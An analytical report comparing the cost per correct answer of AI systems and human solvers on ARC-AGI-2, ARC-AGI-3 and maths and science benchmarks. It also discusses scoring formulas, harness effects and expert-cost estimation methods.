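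| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum effort | 61.4% | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | about $0.21 | about $0.23 |

GPT-5.2 and Poetiq's system scored about the same in the same month, but a correct answer from Poetiq's system cost 16 times as much. Less than eight months later, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored more than eight points higher than GPT-5.2, at about 1/55 of the cost per correct answer.

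The contest figures aren't directly comparable with the others. Entries run without internet access on hardware supplied by the platform Kaggle, and their costs appear to be the value of the whole computing allowance divided by the number of puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the allowance as $50 for 120 puzzles, which would be 42 cents each. But Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* says a run covers 240 puzzles, the semi-private and private sets together. That would be 21 cents each, close to the 20 cents ARC Prize reported for the 2025 winner. An entry that finished early would have cost less.

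The table's estimate for the 2026 winner assumes that the allowance was still worth $50. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set, that three other teams also passed 85%, and that the benchmark is now effectively saturated. If the $50 assumption is right, the best contest score rose from 24% to 91% in a year with no increase in cost.

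One of the leading entries runs a large model on this small budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four Nvidia L4 graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of an open model each write and test small programs that transform the grids, and then a separate step inspects the results and revises the answers. The model has 176 billion parameters, far too many for those chips in its original form, so the team removed some of its specialised sub-networks and compressed the rest to three bits per parameter. At $50 a run, each chip would cost about $1.04 an hour.

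Some systems are far cheaper but solve far fewer puzzles. Case and Danger built a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles at a reported $0.000035 per puzzle attempted, or about a fortieth of a cent per correct answer. These figures assume that a processor-hour costs less than half a cent. Even at ten times that price, a correct answer would cost about a quarter of a cent.

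GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score as of late 2026, 95.8%, which ARC Prize announced and Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The LessWrong author had predicted that no system would ever pass 95%, because he suspected that some puzzles have several equally good answers and that even a perfect solver would sometimes miss the intended one. A score of 95.8% on 120 puzzles leaves room for only about five such puzzles, so most of the ones that testers missed were probably hard rather than ambiguous.

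Another possibility is that models have learned what ARC's designers tend to have in mind. ARC Prize suspects that recent models overfit, and overfitting can extend even to hidden puzzles if they closely resemble the public ones, as they do by design in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues matched the public and hidden evaluation sets so that people's average accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. This makes scores on the sets comparable, but it also makes practice on the public puzzles more useful, whereas the human testers had only a short tutorial.

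### When the machine became cheaper

Per correct answer, a machine was cheaper than people from the start. At the March 2025 launch, the 2024 contest winner cost $8.33 per correct answer, half the human figure, but it solved only 3% of the puzzles. By November 2025, NVARC cost 83 cents per correct answer, less than every human figure, but it solved only 24%, so neither system would have suited a buyer who wanted most of the puzzles solved.

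For systems that scored about as well as the average tester, the date depends on the human figure:

| Human cost per solved puzzle | What it counts | Cheaper model, by |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | Everything ARC Prize paid | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| $5 | The bonus alone | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
| $2 | The low end of ARC Prize's "true limit" | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 |
| $1.74 | 2.7 minutes at $24 an hour, with failures | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 |

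The first two rows use the 53% average, which GPT-5.2 nearly matched. With ARC Prize's 60%, all four rows would show July 2026. If the right average is 66%, DeepSeek's model also falls short, but the 2026 contest winner scores well above it at about 23 cents per correct answer. No system has matched the panel's 100% at any price.

Since July 2026, AI has been cheaper than people whichever human figure is used. A correct answer from DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 6.5 cents. The lowest human figure in the table is 27 times as much, and the $17 figure is 260 times as much. A person who takes 2.7 minutes per attempt and succeeds 62% of the time would have to work for about 90 cents an hour to match DeepSeek's cost.

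## ARC-AGI-3: counting moves instead of money

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, scores players on how few moves they need, regardless of what those moves cost. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player on nearly every level. But it cost about $342 per solved game, while people solved somewhat easier games for about $35 each.

### The games

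Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In the game bp35, for example, players have to find out that gravity can point upwards and that clicking on a green support removes it.

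Each game has at least six levels, and players must finish each one to reach the next. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize wanted random play to solve any non-introductory level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games: 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the annual contest. ARC Prize deliberately made the public games easier and gave the private ones largely different rules, so that practising on the public games would help little.

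### How the score works

ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that an AI system finishes, the human baseline (a number of moves) is divided by the system's own number of moves, and the result is squared:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human moves}}{\text{AI moves}}\right)^2$$

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves, a system that finishes in 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

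Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system plays a six-level game, matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many moves on levels 4 and 5, and never finishes level 6:

$$\frac{(1+2+3)\times 1 + (4+5)\times 0.25 + 6 \times 0}{1+2+3+4+5+6} = \frac{8.25}{21} \approx 39\%$$

The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, which here is 15/21, or 71%. The overall score is the average over all games.

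A system that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit, which can make up for a weak level in the same game. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two limits on this credit. Its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level could score up to 132%, but its text sets the maximum at 115%. ARC Prize also states in its scoring documentation that a level can receive "at most 1.15", so the formula seems to be a mistake.

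The difference matters for a system that takes very few moves on the first five levels of a six-level game but many on the last. With a 115% maximum, it can take about 1.26 times as many moves as the baseline on level 6 and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could take about 2.3 times as many.

To limit its costs, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of moves on a level. A finished level therefore scores at least 4%, and the 100-move example above could not occur in an official test because the run would end after 50 moves.

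The cut-off can greatly lower a system's score because it also prevents the system from playing later levels. ARC Prize calls the effect negligible, since play slow enough to trigger the cut-off would earn almost nothing anyway, but that is true only of the level itself. A system that needed six times the baseline on level 1 of a six-level game and then matched the baseline on all the others would score 95% without the cut-off and zero with it. This is an extreme case, but slow exploration followed by competent play is a reasonable way to learn a game.

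### Why reasoning between moves doesn't count

Only inputs that affect the game count as moves, so a model can reason at length, call a tool or draft several plans without using a move.

ARC Prize wanted one measure that applies equally to people and machines. *ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources an intelligent system might save, then uses moves to represent them all, a decision the paper calls "opinionated". A move is the same for every player, whereas human thinking time and tokens have no common unit. Moves are also a proxy for experience with the game, so counting them brings the score closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than a dollar figure would.

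The move count covers both exploration (finding out how the game works) and execution (using that knowledge to win). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a trial contest with six games. The winning program used 255,964 moves and finished 18 levels, about 14,000 moves per level. It learned to predict which clicks would change the picture and otherwise acted more or less at random. A score based only on finished levels would not have shown this inefficiency.

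The rule works well against programs like that, which make many moves with little computation, but it doesn't limit a system that makes few moves and runs expensive computation before each one.

### The human study

ARC Prize ran test sessions for members of the public three times a week at a centre in San Francisco, without mentioning AI. In a 90-minute session, people tried about nine games. Like the AI systems, they started each game knowing which controls were available but not what the controls did. Staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. They could restart a level but not play a game twice.

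The paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, with medians of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones. The foundation discarded very short attempts and the sessions of people who rushed through games without really trying.

ARC Prize's cost comparison uses a session fee of $115, the lowest figure ARC Prize has published for that fee. The paper gives a range of $115 to $140, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives about $130 and reports 458 participants.

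As with ARC-AGI-2, a game qualified only if at least two people solved it, and games that failed went back to their designers. Difficulty still varied widely among the 25 public games. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only two of fourteen solved bp35. Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded (42%).

To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few moves they took. At first, it used the second-best player's result. In April 2026 it switched to the median player's, and when the number of finishers is even, it uses whichever of the middle two took more moves. One reason for the switch was that in at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky player could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't match.

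ARC Prize raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115% at the same time. Under the old cap, someone who beat the baseline by a wide margin on all but one level would still have scored below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The new baseline makes no difference when only two or three people finished a level, because the second-best player is both the median of three and the slower of two. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which has the greatest weight in the score.

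### Objections to the score

The human baseline leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the statement "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI figure is an average that includes failures, while the human figure, like the 100% for ARC-AGI-2, reflects what a panel of people solved collectively.

The public results allow a rough estimate of what people would score under the rules for AI. Ten people played each of five public games, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each person finished. Since a game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, those fifty attempts would average at most 67%, and only if everyone matched the baseline on every level they finished. The true average must be lower, because about half of the people who finish a level take more moves than the median.

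ARC Prize defends itself by saying it claims only that people *can* solve every game, and that typically five or more of about ten untrained people solved each one. It also says the median finisher represents "typical proficient" play. That is a reasonable standard for a game player, but the median finisher isn't the average person, and the launch slogan makes it easy to confuse the two.

Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes systems that need more moves than people. ARC Prize argues that without it, a system that needs twice as many moves would still get 50%, which would make it hard to distinguish nearly human play from clearly inferior play. But squaring and weighting also make weak systems look almost incapable. A model that finishes only level 1 of every six-level game, in three times the baseline moves, scores 0.5%. With no squaring and equal weights, it would score 5.6%. The scoring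 rule could therefore account for a factor of ten in the lowest results, although 5.6% would still be very poor.

The 115% cap has the opposite effect, hiding how far ahead of people a system is. ARC Prize introduced it so that a loophole, such as a 2-move solution to a level that takes people 20 moves, wouldn't dominate the average. That concern is valid, but the cap also gives the same score to a system that needs 7% fewer moves than the baseline and one that needs 70% fewer. Once systems overtake people, the score stops being informative and the raw move counts become more useful.

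### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows results on the semi-private games, except for the contest winner, which played fully private ones. In ARC Prize's standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and selects which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the model company's own methods for preserving the model's reasoning. The last column is the total cost divided by 55 games, and a dash means no cost is available.

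| 2026 | System | Harness | Score | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | standard | 1.5% | about $180 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | standard | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | standard | 62.7% | $475 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, high effort | adapter | 99.9% | $342 |
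| December | Gemini 4 Argon | standard | 49.8% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | adapter | 97.5% | – |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | standard | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | standard | 70.3% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | adapter | 100% | – |
| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | own | 72.56% | – |

At launch, Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models scored even lower than Claude Opus 4.6. The total of about $10,000 for Opus 4.8 comes from *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a repost of ARC Prize's announcement. The Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December scores are from Faisal.

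Even without the adapter, the best standard score rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in about nine months. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison TNW itself had published, because the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, for both input and output. If it used as many tokens as the 99.9% run, its perfect score would have cost about $274 per game.

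The contest entries are much cheaper. Frieder describes one that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 card for nine hours. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves and keep files of which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out. If renting the card costs $2 an hour, the run costs $18, or 33 cents for each of 55 games. At $10 an hour, each game would cost $1.64. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the system, which included further training of an open model on recordings of agents at work.

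### Why more reasoning often cost less

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings in both harnesses. Here are the scores and the costs per game:

| Effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
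| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

In the adapter, every increase in effort lowered the cost. In the standard harness, the cost fell steadily from medium effort upwards, and maximum effort cost about half as much as none. More reasoning usually raises the cost of a grid puzzle, but in a game every move adds to the cost, because the model must read the new grid and its notes before acting.

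Using fewer moves can save a lot of money, because ARC Prize lets a model use up to five times the human median on a level before stopping it. A model that makes no progress can reach that limit, while one that solves the level efficiently may need only half the median. The second model makes a tenth as many moves, so it could spend nearly ten times as much on each and still cost less. ARC Prize doesn't list the number of moves at each effort setting, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the steady decline in the adapter column.

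Low effort in the standard harness doesn't fit the pattern, because it cost less than medium effort and also scored much lower. One likely reason for the lower cost is that a model that fails early never reaches the later levels, so the run doesn't include the cost of playing them. A low cost can therefore result from either efficient play or early failure, and only the score distinguishes them.

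More surprisingly, the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort. The harness may be responsible. According to the harness's instructions to the model, the entire reply carries over to the next turn, but The Decoder reports that the harness discards the model's reasoning after each action. With reasoning switched off, the model may do its thinking in the reply, which the harness keeps, whereas at low effort some of that thinking would move into the reasoning and be lost. The adapter keeps both the reply and the reasoning, and low effort scored slightly higher than no reasoning when the model used it.

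A model that loses its reasoning uses more tokens because it has to work out the same things again. Across the 167 cases in which GPT-6 Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs about 3.7 times faster. Besides preserving reasoning, the adapter uses compaction, which condenses a long history to fit the model's input.

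OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on both retained reasoning and compaction tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In the public game cd82, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the two settings on. Eight of the eleven people who tried the game solved it.

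ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up leaves out provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly. With a harness specially built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who design them. The adapter, by contrast, uses general features that any OpenAI customer can switch on. Since September, ARC Prize has published results from both the standard set-up and the adapter.

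The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people. A person who has just worked out what a lever does remembers it on the next move without writing it down. The standard harness removes this kind of memory, which every human tester had. It is still useful for comparing models with each other, although it may favour those that put more of their thinking into the reply.

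### $342 against $35

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or $342 for each of the 55 games. This is also the cost per solved game, because a score of 99.9% means it finished every level, assuming the private games have no more levels than the public ones, which have up to ten. Missing the last level of a single ten-level game would have lowered the overall score to below 99.7%.

ARC Prize sets the AI bill beside the $12.78 in fees it paid people per game attempted, a ratio of 27 to 1. But people fail more often than they succeed. With the 42% success rate from the public games and the $5 bonus, a solved game costs

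$$\frac{\$12.78}{0.424} + \$5 \approx \$35$$

and the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. The human figure varies with what it includes:

| Human cost | Per attempt | Per solved game | GPT-6 Astra costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115 fee, nine games per session | $12.78 | $35 | 10 times as much |
| $115 fee, six games per session | $19.32 | $51 | 7 times as much |
| Playing time only, at $24 an hour | $3.55 | $8.37 | 41 times as much |

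(The fee rows include the bonus only in the cost per solved game.)

The table includes the second row because the study's totals don't quite agree. If each of the 486 participants came once, 2,893 attempts would be about six per person, not nine. The attempts and sessions that ARC Prize discarded probably explain much of the difference, but it paid for those too. The third row uses the average playing time of 8.9 minutes, which is longer than the median.

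All three rows use results from public games, while GPT-6 Astra's bill is for semi-private ones, which are harder for both people and AI. A solved semi-private game would therefore cost more than $35 with human players. If ten people try a game and only two solve it, the minimum for ARC Prize to include it, each solution costs $69, which is a rough upper limit. Even if every semi-private game were that hard, GPT-6 Astra would cost about five times as much as a person.

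Getting every game solved would also cost a little more than $35 per game, because hard games take more attempts. Trying new players one at a time until someone succeeds would cost about $40 per game on the public set.

At maximum effort in the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run also cost slightly less, $315 per game, but this was still several times more than people cost. Frieder's contest entry spends less on computing than a person would earn at an ordinary wage, but it plays at a lower standard than GPT-6 Astra, and its developers prepared it for these games.

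### Efficient learning or heavy computation

GPT-6 Astra's low move count could mean that it learns unusually quickly from what it sees, or that it does an enormous amount of calculation before each move. Both explanations could be true, but they apply to different parts of a game.

A chess program can search millions of positions between moves because it already knows the rules. A new player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to discover the rules by making moves. Reasoning can help the player choose what to try, but the player still has to try it to see what happens. Using few moves during exploration is therefore fairly good evidence of efficient learning. It is weaker evidence during execution, because a player who knows the rules can test plans mentally or in code without making moves.

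Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, provide data that separate the two. They asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games and kept 144 successful attempts by 64 players. They also collected 250 published attempts by AI systems, 150 of them with specialised harnesses. For each game, they listed the rules and noted when a player first triggered each rule and when they first showed they understood it.

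| Average number of moves | People | AI systems with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| From first triggering a rule to recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |
| From knowing all the rules to finishing the level | 95.1 | 49.2 |

The AI systems were ahead in both phases, but their lead was larger in the learning phase, where they needed about a quarter as many moves. If their advantage came only from calculating plans, it should have appeared mainly in the second row.

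The first row probably exaggerates the difference, though. AI systems write their conclusions down, while people often understand something before they say it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that speech doesn't capture every change in understanding. They also told players that detailed commentary mattered more than speed. A language model did most of the labelling, but the researchers found few errors when they checked it manually.

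The AI systems used fewer moves than the people but failed about as often. The people made 1,002 attempts that failed to reach an intended goal in 144 games, and the AI systems made 822 in 119 games, about seven per game for both.

The AI systems also used more prior knowledge than people did. They recognised 7% to 11% of rules before triggering them, depending on the system, compared with 4% for people. One system related a game to peg solitaire, and another recognised the logic of the puzzle Lights Out. People made such comparisons too, for example with the teleport pipes in Mario. Such knowledge saves moves, but the move count doesn't include the experience it came from, which for a large model is a vast amount of text.

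There is also plenty of evidence of heavy computation. Liu and colleagues' players made about 950 moves per solved game. If GPT-6 Astra needed half as many, its $342 comes to 72 cents per move, enough for about 14,000 output tokens. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize doesn't compare that test with the human results, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

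In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra had no such tools, but it developed a compact notation for recording where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindicating a long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The games test its robustness only in a limited way, because their rules never change at random and each level has a fixed goal.

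ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it understands a game, plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

Incentives may explain part of the human disadvantage. ARC Prize paid people for solving games within a fixed 90 minutes but did not reward them for using fewer moves. Pressing a key takes a fraction of a second, so trying something was often quicker than thinking it through. GPT-6 Astra did not have that time pressure, and even a model with few ideas about a game can think for thousands of tokens before making a move. If ARC Prize charged its testers a few cents per move, they would probably think longer too, and the human baseline would drop to fewer moves.

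## Maths and science questions: estimating what an expert would charge

ARC Prize knows what its human testers cost because it paid them. For most benchmarks, nobody hired experts to answer the questions. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) estimate what experts would cost. For each benchmark, they decide what qualifications a solver needs, find an hourly rate for people with those qualifications, and multiply it by an estimated time per question.

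This method works tolerably for easy questions but can go badly wrong on the hardest ones, mainly because it assumes that the expert always finds the answer. At a 2025 contest described in the research group Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, teams of strong mathematicians needed about five person-hours for each correct answer, which comes to more than $500 at $100 an hour. Each answer would cost $20 under the method *Cost-of-Pass* uses for contest problems.

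### The price list

| Benchmark | Questions | Hourly rate | Time per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | US high-school maths contest | $45–100 | 12 minutes | $9–20 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | $100 | 35 minutes | $58 |
| MATH-500 | Competition maths of mixed difficulty | $35–60 | 12 minutes | $7–12 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | $33–55 | 3.7 minutes | $2–3.50 |
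| BBQ | Short questions that test for social bias | $15 | 24 seconds | 10 cents |
| Two-digit addition | Sums | $10–20 | 2–3 seconds | 1–2 cents |

For AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the time comes from the contest rules, which allow three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, and the rate is what US tutors charge for test preparation. The MATH-500 estimate uses the same 12 minutes but a lower tutoring rate. The GSM8K time comes from a study in which crowd workers solved about four problems in 15 minutes, but the rate is what private maths tutors in New Jersey charge. For GPQA Diamond, the time is how long skilled non-experts spent on a question, and the rate is what the dataset's creators paid experts. The addition row combines speed targets for young schoolchildren with the pay of freelance data-entry workers.

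The BBQ row is the only one where the pay rate and the time come from the same people, crowd workers who earned about $15 an hour. At that wage, a GSM8K problem would cost 93 cents, less than half the low estimate.

Such errors hardly matter for the easiest tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 89% of the sums right at about 0.005 cents per correct answer. By the table's estimate, a person would cost at least 200 times as much, so the model would still be far cheaper if the human figure were ten times too high.

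### How two cents became $2.03

Erol and colleagues call the cost per correct answer the cost-of-pass. They then define a frontier, which is the cheapest available way to get each problem solved:

$$V_p = \min\left(\min_m \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)},\ C_{\text{expert}}(p)\right)$$

Here $C_m(p)$ is what model $m$ costs per attempt at problem $p$, and $R_m(p)$ is how often it solves that problem. The expert's cost is the top of the range in the table, and the expert always solves the problem. If no model ever solves a problem, the models' cost is infinite and the expert is the cheapest option. The frontier for a benchmark is the average of $V_p$ over its problems.

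The results for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, show how much the expert's fee matters. AIME 2024 consists of two exams with 30 problems in total, and o3-mini tried each problem eight times. An attempt cost about 2 cents and 77.08% of attempts succeeded, so simple division gives 2.6 cents per correct answer. Yet the frontier with o3-mini as the only model was $2.03. The paper doesn't break this figure down, but only one split fits:

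- 3 problems that the model never solved: 3 × $20 = $60
- 27 problems that it solved at least once: about 90 cents in total, or 3.3 cents each
- average: $60.90 ÷ 30 = $2.03

About 98% of the frontier cost is therefore the expert's assumed fee, and the figure mostly reflects how many problems o3-mini never solved.

Eight attempts are too few to show that a model can never solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Its true cost per correct answer would be 40 cents, but the calculation would use $20. One success on one of the three problems would have cut the frontier from $2.03 to about $1.37. The paper's 95% confidence interval, $2.03 to $2.70, doesn't account for this possibility because it comes from simulated repeats based on the observed success rates. A problem with an observed rate of zero stays unsolved in every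 repeat.

The frontier also applies only if the buyer knows in advance which problems to send to the expert. A buyer who ran o3-mini once on every problem and hired an expert after each failure would pay about $4.60 per problem, and would still need a way to recognise the failures.

Bringing in an expert for problems a model fails to solve is sensible in principle, because running the model many more times can cost much more. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved an average of 11.1 of 15 AIME problems with one sample per problem, and 13.9 when a scoring program chose among 1,000 samples per problem. Erol and colleagues measured a cost of 52 cents per o1 attempt. At that price, the 2.8 additional problems would have cost about $2,800 each.

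Majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, didn't lower the frontier on any of the six benchmarks. This is expected because voting multiplies the cost of the problems a model already solves, and on a problem it solves only occasionally, a wrong answer usually wins.

### AIME and GPQA Diamond in 2026

Those results are now history. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has stopped running both benchmarks on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. Vals AI's *AIME* has a top score of 98.13%, as of April 2026, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* has one of 95.45%, as of September. Both pages list token prices and the number of tokens per question. Charging every token at the output rate gives an upper limit on the cost:

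| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.13% | 12.8 cents | 13.1 cents |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Grok 4 Fast | 91.25% | 0.4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | 9.2 cents | 9.7 cents |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.67% | 1.2 cents | 1.3 cents |

Gemini attempted each of the 60 AIME problems eight times and failed only nine of the 480 attempts. It can have failed all eight attempts on at most one problem, so even with a $20 expert available, the frontier would be below 50 cents.

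The price of a model's answers also depends on how the model is run. In Vals AI's test, o3-mini scored 86.46% and cost up to 5.1 cents per attempt, compared with 77% and 2 cents in *Cost-of-Pass*. Including the 2025 problems may explain some of the difference, but the model also used far more tokens, presumably because of a higher effort setting.

Both benchmarks are public, so models may have seen some of these questions in training. Erol and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results may be optimistic for unfamiliar problems.

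### Experts on GPQA

GPQA's creators had experts write science questions and then had other experts in the same field try to answer them. They also tested people from outside the field, who could search the web. David Rein, the dataset's lead author, reported the pay and times in a 2024 post for NYU's Alignment Research Group. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average and needed roughly 15 minutes to answer and check a question. The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes.

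*Cost-of-Pass* multiplies the experts' wage by the time spent by people who didn't know the subject. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the experts' own times, which are a better source and are included in the dataset.

Assuming that experts are nearly always right is a mistake in the other direction. According to Rein, experts agreed with the question writer 65% of the time. They acknowledged their own mistake in a quarter of the disagreements, and counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%. The remaining 26% may include faulty questions.

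These rates are for all the questions the creators collected, while the models' scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts on Diamond, but at least the second figure must come from a larger set. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts got right, so the non-experts' average can't exceed 33.3%.

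The original experts' accuracy on Diamond wouldn't be a fair measure either, because Diamond, like ARC-AGI-2, includes only questions that people had already answered correctly. A question qualified only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake.

A fair test needs new people, and OpenAI recruited some in 2024, all with PhDs. They scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. If they took 15 minutes per question at $100 an hour, a correct answer cost

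$$\frac{\$25}{0.70} \approx \$36$$

The $58 estimate is about 60% too high, because overstating the time raises it more than overstating the accuracy lowers it. Using the non-experts' time with their own 34% success rate would give $172.

The $36 estimate is rough because Rein gives the 15 minutes as part of an approximate budget, and OpenAI's PhDs may have worked faster or slower. In the *Cost-of-Pass* tests, o1 got 74% of GPQA Diamond right at 25 cents per attempt, or 34 cents per correct answer. It was already slightly more accurate than the PhDs recruited for the 2024 comparison, at about a hundredth of their estimated cost.

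The GPQA frontier with o1 was $8.07, because questions it never solved were billed at $58. That assumes an expert would have solved all of them. Some may have been too hard for the experts as well, and a few may have had a wrong answer key, so a model would be marked correct only if it made the same mistake as the question writer.

### Contest problems and real solving times

The 12 minutes per AIME question is the time the organisers allow, whether or not the contestant solves it. The median contestant gets four to six of the 15 questions right, according to Vals AI. At $100 an hour, someone working at that level would cost $50 to $75 per correct answer, rather than $20. A good tutor would surely solve more than the median student, but probably not all 15.

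Costs vary widely between questions, which the averages don't show. METR assumes that the longest AIME question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes compared with 5. It then divides each time by the estimated success rate of a strong contestant who solves about ten questions. That rate falls from 98% on question 1 to 10% on question 15. At $100 an hour, a correct answer costs about $8 for question 1 and about $400 for question 15.

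The problems a model never solves are probably among the hardest, so pricing them at the average is a mistake. If o3-mini's three unsolved problems were all as hard as METR's question 15, its frontier would be about $40, not $2.03. Hiring a top contestant would lower that figure, as METR points out, but such people are rarer and may charge more.

Epoch AI's contest provides measurements instead of assumptions. It took place on 30 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*, and used 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark with problems ranging from undergraduate level to ones that would challenge leading mathematicians. About forty exceptional undergraduates and people with or working towards a PhD competed in eight teams. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI.

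The average team solved 19% of the problems, which makes about 35 correct answers across the eight teams. Together they solved about eight different problems, or 35%. The cost can be calculated in several ways:

| Method | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|
| Contest rules: 4.5 hours ÷ 23 problems, at $100 an hour | $20 |
| What Epoch AI paid, about $5,950 ÷ 35 answers | $170 |
| All 180 person-hours at $100 an hour ÷ 35 answers | $514 |

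The first row applies the method that *Cost-of-Pass* uses for AIME. The time allowed per problem is almost the same, 11.7 minutes in the FrontierMath contest and 12 in AIME, although FrontierMath is far harder. The last row uses the same hourly rate, but its estimate is 26 times as high. A factor of five comes from the team size of about five people, and the rest comes from the 19% success rate.

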